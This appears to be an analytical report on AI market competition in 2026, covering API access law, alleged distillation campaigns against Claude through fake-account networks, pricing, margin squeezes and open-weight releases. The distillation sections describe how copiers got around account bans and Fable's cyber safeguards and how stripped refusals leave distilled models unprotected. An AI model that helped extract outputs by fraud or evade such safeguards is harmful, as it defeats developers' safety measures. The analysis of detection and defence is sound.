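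An API fits this description well, because it exists to let other businesses build on a model. If a European court found Anthropic or OpenAI dominant, a tool or router that lost API access would not have to prove that it could not survive without that access. This reasoning would help OpenCode less, since Anthropic built its subscription login for its own apps and already offered outsiders the API. A court might apply the stricter *Bronner* test to access to the subscription's flat rate.

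Under *Android Auto*, a dominant developer would also have to prove any security reasons it gave for refusing supply. OpenAI could probably defend refusing an anonymous router that would not investigate attacks. It would have more trouble justifying its refusal of a router with the same safeguards as an approved competitor, especially if the rejected router sent most of its customers' work to open-weight models.

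## Distillation and the campaign against it

A developer that cannot openly buy access to a rival's model may still obtain the model's answers and train on them. American companies and officials accuse Chinese open-weight developers of collecting such answers on a huge scale through fake accounts. The public evidence that they did so is much stronger than the evidence of how much the answers improved their models.

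### Three ways to learn from a stronger model

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, 2015) described the original method, which trains a smaller model, the student, to perform nearly as well as a more capable one, the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary training, the student learns only from the token that came next in a text, but in distillation it also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the other tokens.

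Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. A loss function measures the mismatch:

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. With natural logarithms, the loss in this example is 0.60. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss, which reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the two sets of probabilities match.

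Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that unlikely tokens would count for more. A model computes a raw score, zᵢ, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising T to 2 flattens the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% to 69%, 21% and 10%. The student trains on a weighted average of the loss from this comparison and the ordinary loss for predicting the right answer.

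A rival usually cannot do this with a closed model. As *DistillGuard* (2026) notes, anyone who distils a model through its API gets only the text it produces, not the underlying scores. The rival sends prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. In the example, the saved answer would be only the word "Canberra". The student model would become more confident in Canberra, but it would not learn that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. The rival could find that out by asking the same question hundreds of times.

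Text still carries a lot of useful information. Worked solutions show a student model how to break a problem into steps, and a coding agent's transcripts show it when to open a file or run a test. But the student learns only from the text the teacher model produces in response to prompts, not from the teacher's weights, training data or hidden reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning partly to make copied transcripts less useful for training.

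A strong model can also grade answers in reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This passes on the teacher's standards, including its mistakes, but not its solutions. The student has to find good answers by itself, so a grader helps little with problems the student never gets right.

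### What Anthropic says happened

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It said the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe replies to questions on subjects such as Chinese dissidents.

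Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. This makes it hard to tell who sent what, but Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence" by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

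Anthropic used technical data to trace the activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched the data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusation more credible, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's matching because it did not publish the underlying records.

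Another accusation became public in June, this time against Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, citing a letter that Bloomberg had seen. According to Freifeld (2026), in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic sent the letter, dated 10 June, to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The figures in the press therefore all come from Anthropic, which was asking the government for help at the time.

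In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger counts for some of them:

| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
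| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The increase is still large. Even if every exchange in the letter had taken place after 1 May, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach the September figure. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million a day. Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed.

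The number of exchanges does not equal the number of training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of them for training. If this is true, the two companies deceived their customers and exposed sensitive data to Anthropic, which would be wrong even if distillation were acceptable.

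### Support, denials and silence

American officials have endorsed the accusations. In a White House warning in April, Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

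OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Since two competing developers and three agencies have named Moonshot, a simple error by Anthropic is unlikely to explain the whole affair. But these sources are not fully independent, because the developers share information with one another and the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records.

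The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes them as saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than government direction. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not answered Reuters in June either, but DeepSeek had rebutted earlier claims that it used American models' outputs.

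The Chinese government has replied on the companies' behalf. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the Commerce Ministry as calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. This defense of the technique does not address the allegation of fake accounts.

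In the same newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is not disinterested, because he used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

### What the answers would cost

If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be 26 billion tokens, which would cost $650,000 at $25 per million. That would be about 12% of DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million and well under 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model can cost.

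This comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the $650,000 pays for data while the other figures pay for training a model. MiniMax would still have to train a base model on trillions of tokens of other text. It would then have to filter the answers, train on them and probably do its own reinforcement learning, all of which takes chips and staff. Anthropic itself says distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

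The estimate also leaves out the tokens that MiniMax sent to Claude. A coding agent may send large parts of a program with every request. If each exchange included 20,000 input tokens at $5 per million, the bill would rise by $1.3 million to nearly $2 million. But unofficial resellers often charge much less than the official price, and people using stolen API keys pay nothing.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is also a poor benchmark. It covers the computing for a final training run, but not earlier experiments or salaries. The Next Web reports that the American agencies also object that it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation. At list prices, a collection as large as MiniMax's would have added $650,000 for the output alone, or nearly $2 million with the input assumed above. If DeepSeek did benefit substantially from distillation, it saved money by not having to develop the same abilities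 itself, and nobody outside the company can reliably estimate how much.

### How much a student gains

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The students were small open models, and the teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone almost every time. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, but the researchers only had enough computing power to test this on models with up to three billion parameters.

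Distillation did more to raise the chance that a student model would solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to raise its chance of being right the first time. The distillation loss function helps explain this, because it heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to a step to which the teacher gives high probability. The student therefore learns to use more approaches, including some that fail, and reinforcement learning then makes it favour the ones that work.

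If frontier models behave the same way, distillation gives a developer a head start, but the developer must still pay for its own reinforcement learning. However, results from small models and school or competition mathematics may not carry over to coding agents. Gains from distillation also depend on how narrow the goal is. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copying one skill, such as coding, from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. It cites substantial gains for single skills and notes that copiers can concentrate a limited number of queries on one valuable ability. Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaigns fits that pattern.

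Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. It says the research also found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, a developer could not keep a student model from gaining these capabilities simply by blocking dangerous questions. But Anthropic gives no measurements, so outsiders cannot judge the size of either effect.

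The dispute over Kimi K3 shows that the exchange counts can prove little about a particular model. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and CyberScoop reports that the September advisory lists Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used for its Kimi models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found researchers who saw no evidence for the charge and some who credited K3's technical innovations.

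Anthropic's September account supports the general claim that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but offers little support for the specific claim about Fable 5. According to the account, Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. Only Moonshot could measure how much Claude contributed to K3, by training K3 again without Claude's answers and comparing the two versions, and it has no reason to pay for that.

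### Whether safeguards survive

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it said that the safeguards do not transfer. The online journal Just Security more carefully says that research suggests distillation can erode safety training and that safeguards do not necessarily carry over.

Distillation cannot copy safeguards that are not part of the model. Anthropic uses separate software to detect dangerous requests and can close a user's account, but a student model trained on Claude's answers gets neither protection. Claude's refusals can carry over because they are text. The student can learn to refuse similar requests if the copier keeps the refusals in the training data, but it has little to learn from if the copier deletes them or asks only about coding.

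The student's developer can also add its own safeguards. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write politically safe answers, which would be a case of using a teacher to make a model more restricted as well as more capable. Whether a distilled model is dangerous therefore depends heavily on what its developer does after the copying. Distillation matters most when the developer does little safety work. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove any safeguards it added.

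Z.ai's alleged attempt to distil Fable gives some evidence that safeguards can limit what a rival copies. According to Anthropic, Z.ai wanted training data on cyberattacks and defence before it released GLM-5.3, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then switched to another American developer's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. GLM-5.3 later became the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's comparison of cyber capabilities, which makes Anthropic's concern more credible but does not prove that the copying worked.

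### Terms that forbid training rivals

Closed developers rely first on contracts to prevent distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. This puts honest open-weight developers at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. A university group or startup that respects its contracts will obey the clause even if it wants only a few thousand sample answers to improve a small open model, while a company that opens accounts under false names will ignore it.

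Honest developers can distil an open-weight model if its licence allows it. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so terms of service meant to protect American companies may lead American open-weight developers to train on outputs from Kimi or GLM. Closed developers could reduce this problem by exempting small research projects or selling licences for distillation. They could still act against anyone who used fake accounts.

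A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a Claude user posts an answer online and a stranger trains a model on it, Anthropic has no contract with the stranger. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts that resellers had collected from Claude users. Anthropic might have a claim against the resellers, but a contract claim against SenseTime would be harder to make.

### Detection and shared warnings

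Developers can also look for copying as it happens. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest copying. Anthropic uses software to find such patterns and asks suspicious users to verify their identity. Stricter checks will inconvenience some honest customers. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) noted that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

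The American agencies have suggested a more troubling defence, in which developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Closing an account is more severe, but the customer can see what has happened and appeal.

Anyone blocked from copying one developer's models can turn to another's, as Z.ai allegedly did, so developers have good reason to share information. They can do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of copying with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. A developer can help others recognise a network of fake accounts without revealing its own prices or plans.

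Competition law allows much of this cooperation, but the companies would face more legal risk if they agreed on which customers to refuse. Such an agreement could amount to a boycott, and an open-weight developer wrongly accused of copying could lose access to all the leading closed models at once. The companies can reduce these risks by sharing the evidence and deciding separately how to respond. Accused customers would also need a way to see the evidence and correct mistakes.

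### Is distillation theft?

The US Trade Representative's description of Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft is hard to fit into existing law. Copyright is a weak basis for the claim. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. Copyright also protects particular wording rather than the skills a student model learns, such as debugging code.

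Trade-secret law gives developers more protection, but only against some of the conduct. An answer that Anthropic sells to any paying customer is not secret, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits reverse engineering. Developers have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning, because they try to keep it secret and the Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A court would still have to decide whether reasoning that a model generates for a customer's request qualifies as a trade secret. Prosecutors have a simpler case against anyone who uses stolen credit cards or API keys, which is illegal whatever the purpose.

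Winning damages from a company in China would be difficult even with a strong claim. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three developers when it accused them in February. The government can impose sanctions without winning a lawsuit, but Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the government's plan will frighten Chinese developers. Amodei's request for stronger action partly responds to these gaps.

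### The charge of inconsistency

Critics point out that closed developers built their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Lichtenberg describes how people mocked Anthropic's February accusations. Months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies for training. It also faced a case over scraping Reddit posts. The Chinese Commerce Ministry likewise accuses the United States of a double standard.

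Closed developers have two replies. Anthropic says it accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to covert campaigns that rely on fraud. American developers also argue that training on books and websites is fair use, a copyright exception that depends partly on whether the new product replaces the original. They can say that a language model does not replace a particular novel, whereas a copier uses Claude's answers to build a direct substitute for Claude. In the authors' case, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not.

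The ruling supports the distinction between learning from a text and obtaining it illegally, but it does not fully clear Anthropic of the charge. Downloading pirated books is more like using stolen API keys than buying access. The Reddit dispute is also awkward for a company that wants others to respect its own restrictions on reuse. And many writers think AI-generated text does compete with theirs.

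A consistent rule would let developers learn from text they obtained honestly and penalize them for using either pirated books or fraudulent accounts. It would prohibit most of the conduct Anthropic alleges, but it would not justify forbidding customers to train open models on answers they have paid for.

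## How prices and free releases are used against rivals

In 2026 the largest closed developers cut the prices of their models. A closed developer can compete this way with a rival's published weights, which it cannot withdraw. Customers gain from lower prices whatever the motive, but the gain may not last if the cuts drive out the rivals that kept prices low, or if a developer charges the makers of independent tools so much for its model that they cannot compete with its own tool. Free releases also put pressure on rivals, because a company that earns its money elsewhere can give away what its rivals need to sell.

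### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to an AFP article on TechCentral.ie. AFP called the OpenAI model a flagship, but it was probably GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a cut of the same size to Luna's price. Friar said Luna now cost less than some Chinese open-weight models.

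PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens on 17 July. Luna cost $6, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, cost $30. If $6 was Luna's price before the cut, the new price would be $1.20. A 20% cut would bring Opus down to $20.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July at $15, or 60% of the price of Opus 4.8. By November, according to AFP, Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's price cut therefore did not narrow the price gap with the leading open-weight model.

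Large customers often pay less than the list price. Econ Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, a newsletter from the chief economist of the payments company Ramp, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer discounts to win business contracts. In Ramp's spending records, the average price American companies paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, partly because developers cut prices and partly because customers chose cheaper models.

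Prices would probably have fallen a long way even without open-weight models, because better chips and more efficient models also push them down. The research firm Morningstar, cited by AFP, estimates that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance has fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents now.

### How much pressure open models apply

The router company Vercel publishes monthly figures on how its customers divide their work. The figures for June and July come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. The ratios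 in the last column are each group's share of spending divided by its share of tokens.

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Average price of a closed token compared with an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 8 times |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% | 8 times |

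Anthropic's premium was probably larger than the closed developers' average. It took 64% of spending in August. Even if it had processed every token that open models did not, its tokens would have cost 5.8 times as much as the open models' tokens. In July, when Vercel also published Anthropic's share of tokens, the ratio was about nine. Vercel values every request at list price, so these ratios overstate what Anthropic earned from customers with discounts.

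At first, closed models did not get cheaper in response to open ones. Open models' share of tokens almost tripled between April and June, yet the average price of a token from a closed frontier model rose by about 12% in June. In July the average price across the whole router fell by 13.6%. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models, so almost all of the fall came from customers moving work to cheaper models rather than from developers cutting prices.

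Some large companies have done the same. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small price differences matter. Stripe cut the cost of running its models 73% by hosting open ones itself, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), an article on a Mozilla study.

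Open models took longer to win the most valuable work. In July, Anthropic collected more than 80% of Vercel customers' spending on coding agents. One reason is that the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task, as PitchBook points out. If a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in four, a finished task costs $4 on average. With a model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, the average is $3.33.

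Anthropic has not tried to match the prices of the cheapest models. Its own cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of the router's average price per token in July, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth. Vercel concluded that developers were competing on price in "the part of the market with the least money in it". That would explain why OpenAI cut Luna's price the most.

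Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have begun to change this. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and accounted for nearly all of the growth in open models' share of spending in July. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that by November's index Anthropic's share of spending had fallen to about 32%, half its level in December 2025. Anthropic still had 64% in August, so most of the fall came within a few months. OpenAI's share had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%. Customers' spending on images and video also reached a record, which would reduce Anthropic's share even if spending on Claude stayed the same. Vercel may also have changed what it counts.

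Ramp's data suggest that closed developers also put a lot of pressure on each other. Only 3.6% of the businesses on its platform use open-source or Chinese models, yet between 1 August and early September the average price they paid for OpenAI's tokens fell by 38% to 48 cents per million, and the price for Anthropic's fell by 22% to 90 cents. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably still had some pricing power but was losing it as OpenAI won customers on price. The 3.6% may be too low, since a company that rents an open model from Amazon pays Amazon rather than the model's developer. Even so, rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic explains more of the fall among Ramp's customers than direct competition from open models does.

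Many customers also find it hard to replace a closed model completely. In the Mozilla survey that @IT describes, half of the developers adding AI features to applications used both open and closed models. Of the teams using open models, 51% had got them into a working product, compared with 63% of those using closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap more to a shortage of operating tools and trust than to the models' abilities.

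### When a low price breaks the law

Luna's price cut raises the possibility of predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave and then charges more. The leading American case, *Brooke Group* (1993), also involved a cheap substitute for an expensive product, the generic cigarettes that Liggett had introduced. Liggett accused Brown & Williamson, which mainly sold more expensive brands, of selling its own generics below cost to force Liggett's prices up.

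The Supreme Court required both a price below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and a realistic prospect of recoupment, meaning that the seller would later recover its losses through higher prices. Liggett had evidence that its rival sold below cost for 18 months, but it lost because the Court thought recoupment unlikely.

Open weights make recoupment even harder. Suppose OpenAI lost $500 million on Luna and DeepSeek gave up as a result. If OpenAI then raised its prices to recover the money, other companies could still host DeepSeek's last model and undercut OpenAI. OpenAI would also have to share any gain with Anthropic and Google, which had not paid for the campaign.

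However, this protection wears off because customers now abandon models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports Vercel's estimate that a model has a half-life of about six weeks, so old weights might hold prices down only briefly. A predatory campaign could work if it discouraged developers from releasing new models, but it would have to outlast companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia, which can fund open models with revenue from their other businesses.

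European law is stricter, though it applies only to dominant companies. In *AKZO* (1991), a Dutch chemicals company had cut its prices for flour additives to stop a small English competitor from expanding into plastics. The Court of Justice set two thresholds:

- A price below average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with each extra unit sold, is presumed abusive.
- A price above that level but below average total cost is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

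The European Court of Justice confirmed in *France Télécom* (2009) that regulators do not have to prove that a company could recoup its losses. But an AI developer that has promised to pay for chips whether it uses them or not has low variable costs, so its price may stay above average variable cost even after a steep cut. A regulator would then need evidence of a plan to eliminate competitors, such as internal emails.

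Under *AKZO*, a market share of 50% is also evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel was above 50% in August and well below it by November. Courts look for shares that last, and a router's customers can change models with one line of code, so these figures would not show whether Anthropic is dominant in a wider market.

### Subscriptions and the price of the API

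The gap between Claude's subscription and API prices, which led to the dispute over outside harnesses, also affects companies that sell independent coding tools. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's top individual plan cost $200 a month. Using the same model through a competing tool normally meant paying API prices, which for Opus were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

Suppose each request contains 20,000 input tokens and produces 2,000 output tokens. The input costs 10 cents and the output 5 cents, so $200 pays for about 1,300 requests. A programmer whose agent makes 1,000 requests on each of 20 working days a month would owe $3,000 for API use. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently processed and stored, which could reduce the bill to about $1,200. A company that sold this programmer an independent tool for $200 a month would still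 lose at least $1,000 a month.

Real bills can be high too. @IT reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month for each tool. But a programmer who makes only 500 requests a month would cost the maker of an independent tool $75, leaving $125 for other expenses and profit. The gap matters most for heavy users, who are also the most likely to look for a specialised tool.

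Competition lawyers call this pattern a margin squeeze. A company sells an input to its competitors, competes with them in selling a finished product, and sets the two prices too close together for them to profit. Here the input is Claude and the finished product is a coding agent.

Anthropic has a more innocent explanation, that a subscription is a volume discount with limits. Subscribers pay even when they use little, and Anthropic can slow them down when its servers are busy. API customers pay only for what they use and expect an answer whenever they ask. Axios notes that Anthropic has struggled to find enough computing power for its users' agents, which gives it a reason to limit heavy use. Claude Code may also be cheaper to serve than a tool that reuses less stored input.

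Limited capacity explains why Anthropic caps subscriptions, but it explains the low price less well. If Anthropic could sell the same computing power through the API for several times as much, it would lose revenue on each heavy subscriber. The discount makes sense if subscriptions fill servers that would otherwise stand idle, if Anthropic expects subscribers to become larger customers, or if it wants to favour Claude Code.

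One test of these explanations is whether an independent toolmaker could get a similar price by buying the same volume and accepting the same limits. Anthropic's separate credit for outside harnesses, introduced in May, suggests that the discount doesn't just reflect volume and limits, because the credit depends on which program a subscriber uses. But Anthropic may give large toolmakers discounts in private contracts, which could remove much of the price difference.

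### American and European law on margin squeezes

American courts give makers of independent tools little help. In *linkLine* (2009), small internet providers bought access to AT&T's telephone lines and complained that it charged them too much while selling its own internet service too cheaply. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty under competition law to sell them access, so they could not challenge its wholesale price. They could challenge the retail price only by meeting the *Brooke Group* test.

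A coding tool's maker would therefore have to compare the $200 subscription with what it costs Anthropic to serve subscribers, not with the API price. For the programmer with the $3,000 bill, the subscription would be below cost if serving Claude cost Anthropic more than about 7% of the API price. But a court would consider all subscribers together, and light users would help pay for heavy ones.

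The European Court of Justice took a different view in *TeliaSonera* (2011), which concerned a Swedish telephone company that sold broadband to households and network access to competing providers. The court treated a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right, even where the company had no legal duty to supply its competitors. The household price and the access price can therefore form an illegal squeeze even if each is lawful separately.

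Under the European test, a court asks whether a competitor as efficient as the dominant company could make a profit. Here, that means asking whether Claude Code could cover its own costs if it had to buy Claude at the price outside tools pay. If the average subscriber's usage would cost more at that price than the subscription does, harm to competition would be likely. If it would cost less, but the difference was too small to cover the other costs of running a coding tool, the complainant would have to show that the squeeze made it harder to compete. Anthropic could still defend its prices by proving that they brought efficiencies that also benefited customers.

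| Case | What a complainant must show | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brooke Group* (US) | A price below cost and a good prospect of recoupment | List prices and the availability of rival models | The cost of serving each model |
| *linkLine* (US) | A duty to supply the tool, or a subscription that fails the *Brooke Group* test | Subscription and API prices | The cost of serving subscribers |
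| *AKZO* (EU) | Dominance, and a price below variable cost or below total cost with a plan to eliminate a rival | List prices and shares of spending on routers | Shares of the whole market, costs and internal plans |
| *TeliaSonera* (EU) | Dominance in supplying the model, and a gap too small for an equally efficient tool | Subscription and API prices | Average use per subscriber, private discounts and Claude Code's own costs |

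### Giving away a model to sell something else

Some companies profit from a free model because they sell a complement, a product that customers use with it. A chipmaker gains from cheap models in roughly the way an airline gains from cheap hotels. Suppose a business will pay up to $10 to have a task done. If the model's developer charges $6, the business can spend at most $4 on computing, but if the model is free, it can spend the full $10.

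This is why Nvidia can afford to publish its own models and support other companies that do the same. *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested in Poolside, a $12 billion model developer that has refocused entirely on open models. Poolside's co-founder Eiso Kant calls the decision ideological, but the company still needs income. A free model from Nvidia makes it harder for both Poolside and OpenAI to charge for a similar one.

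OpenAI sells models, so it is less obvious which of its products gpt-oss helps to sell. A free model of moderate ability takes customers mainly from other cheap models, including Chinese ones, and few from a much stronger GPT model. Companies that build on gpt-oss may buy OpenAI's paid models when they need something better. OpenAI would lose much more by publishing Astra's weights, because customers could then get its best product from any host.

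Meta has put pressure on companies that need to charge high prices, first by giving models away and then by selling one at a low price. Jamison and Yu quote its 2024 explanation for publishing Llama, that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". In 2026 Meta began selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark. Version 1.1, at $4.25 per million output tokens, was the cheapest of the seven closed models that PitchBook compared in July.

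A restrictive licence can limit how far a free release lowers prices. Kimi K3's terms for large hosting businesses protect Moonshot's API from the competitors most able to undercut it. GLM-5.2 has no such restriction and cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, while K3 cost 60% as much as Opus 4.8 for output. The licence may explain part of this difference, but K3 is also very large and expensive to run.

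Predatory pricing law hardly applies to free weights. Another download costs the developer almost nothing, so a price of zero is hardly below variable cost. The developer also cannot raise the price of copies that people already have. The law would be more relevant to a company that hosted an open model for free, because the company would pay for the computing used by every request.

### A formal model of when developers open up

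The economic model that Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, used to estimate the returns to openness also suggests when a developer will open up. It measures openness, O, on a scale from 0 to 1. More openness can attract outside programmers now, and what they discover can help the developer improve its next model. Against these gains, the developer faces a cost:

Cost of openness = (κ/2) × O² + μ × e^(−z × gap) × O

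The first part reflects the risk that rivals will copy what the developer reveals. The second is a penalty for opening a model close to the frontier, where "gap" is the difference between the model's quality and the best available. The positive numbers κ, μ and z set the size of each effect. If z is 5, shrinking the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the penalty about 4.5 times larger. The developer opens the model further until the extra cost of doing so equals the extra gain, which includes present income and the value of a better model later.

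Jamison and Yu used data on 95 open models released by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025 to estimate the gains. They scored quality, q, from 0 to 1 on a benchmark index and found that the effect of openness on a model's adoption was 6.45 − 14.92q. Openness strongly increased adoption for the median model, which scored 0.17. The effect fell to zero at 0.43 and was negative for the best models in the sample. They suggest that the best models are too large for most programmers to run themselves, so access to the weights is less useful.

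They also estimate that 100 more programmers building on a model raise the next version's score by 0.05, about a fifth of the average score. In their account, this long-term reward makes openness worthwhile. But the estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models from five companies and is only weakly significant, so the true effect could be much smaller.

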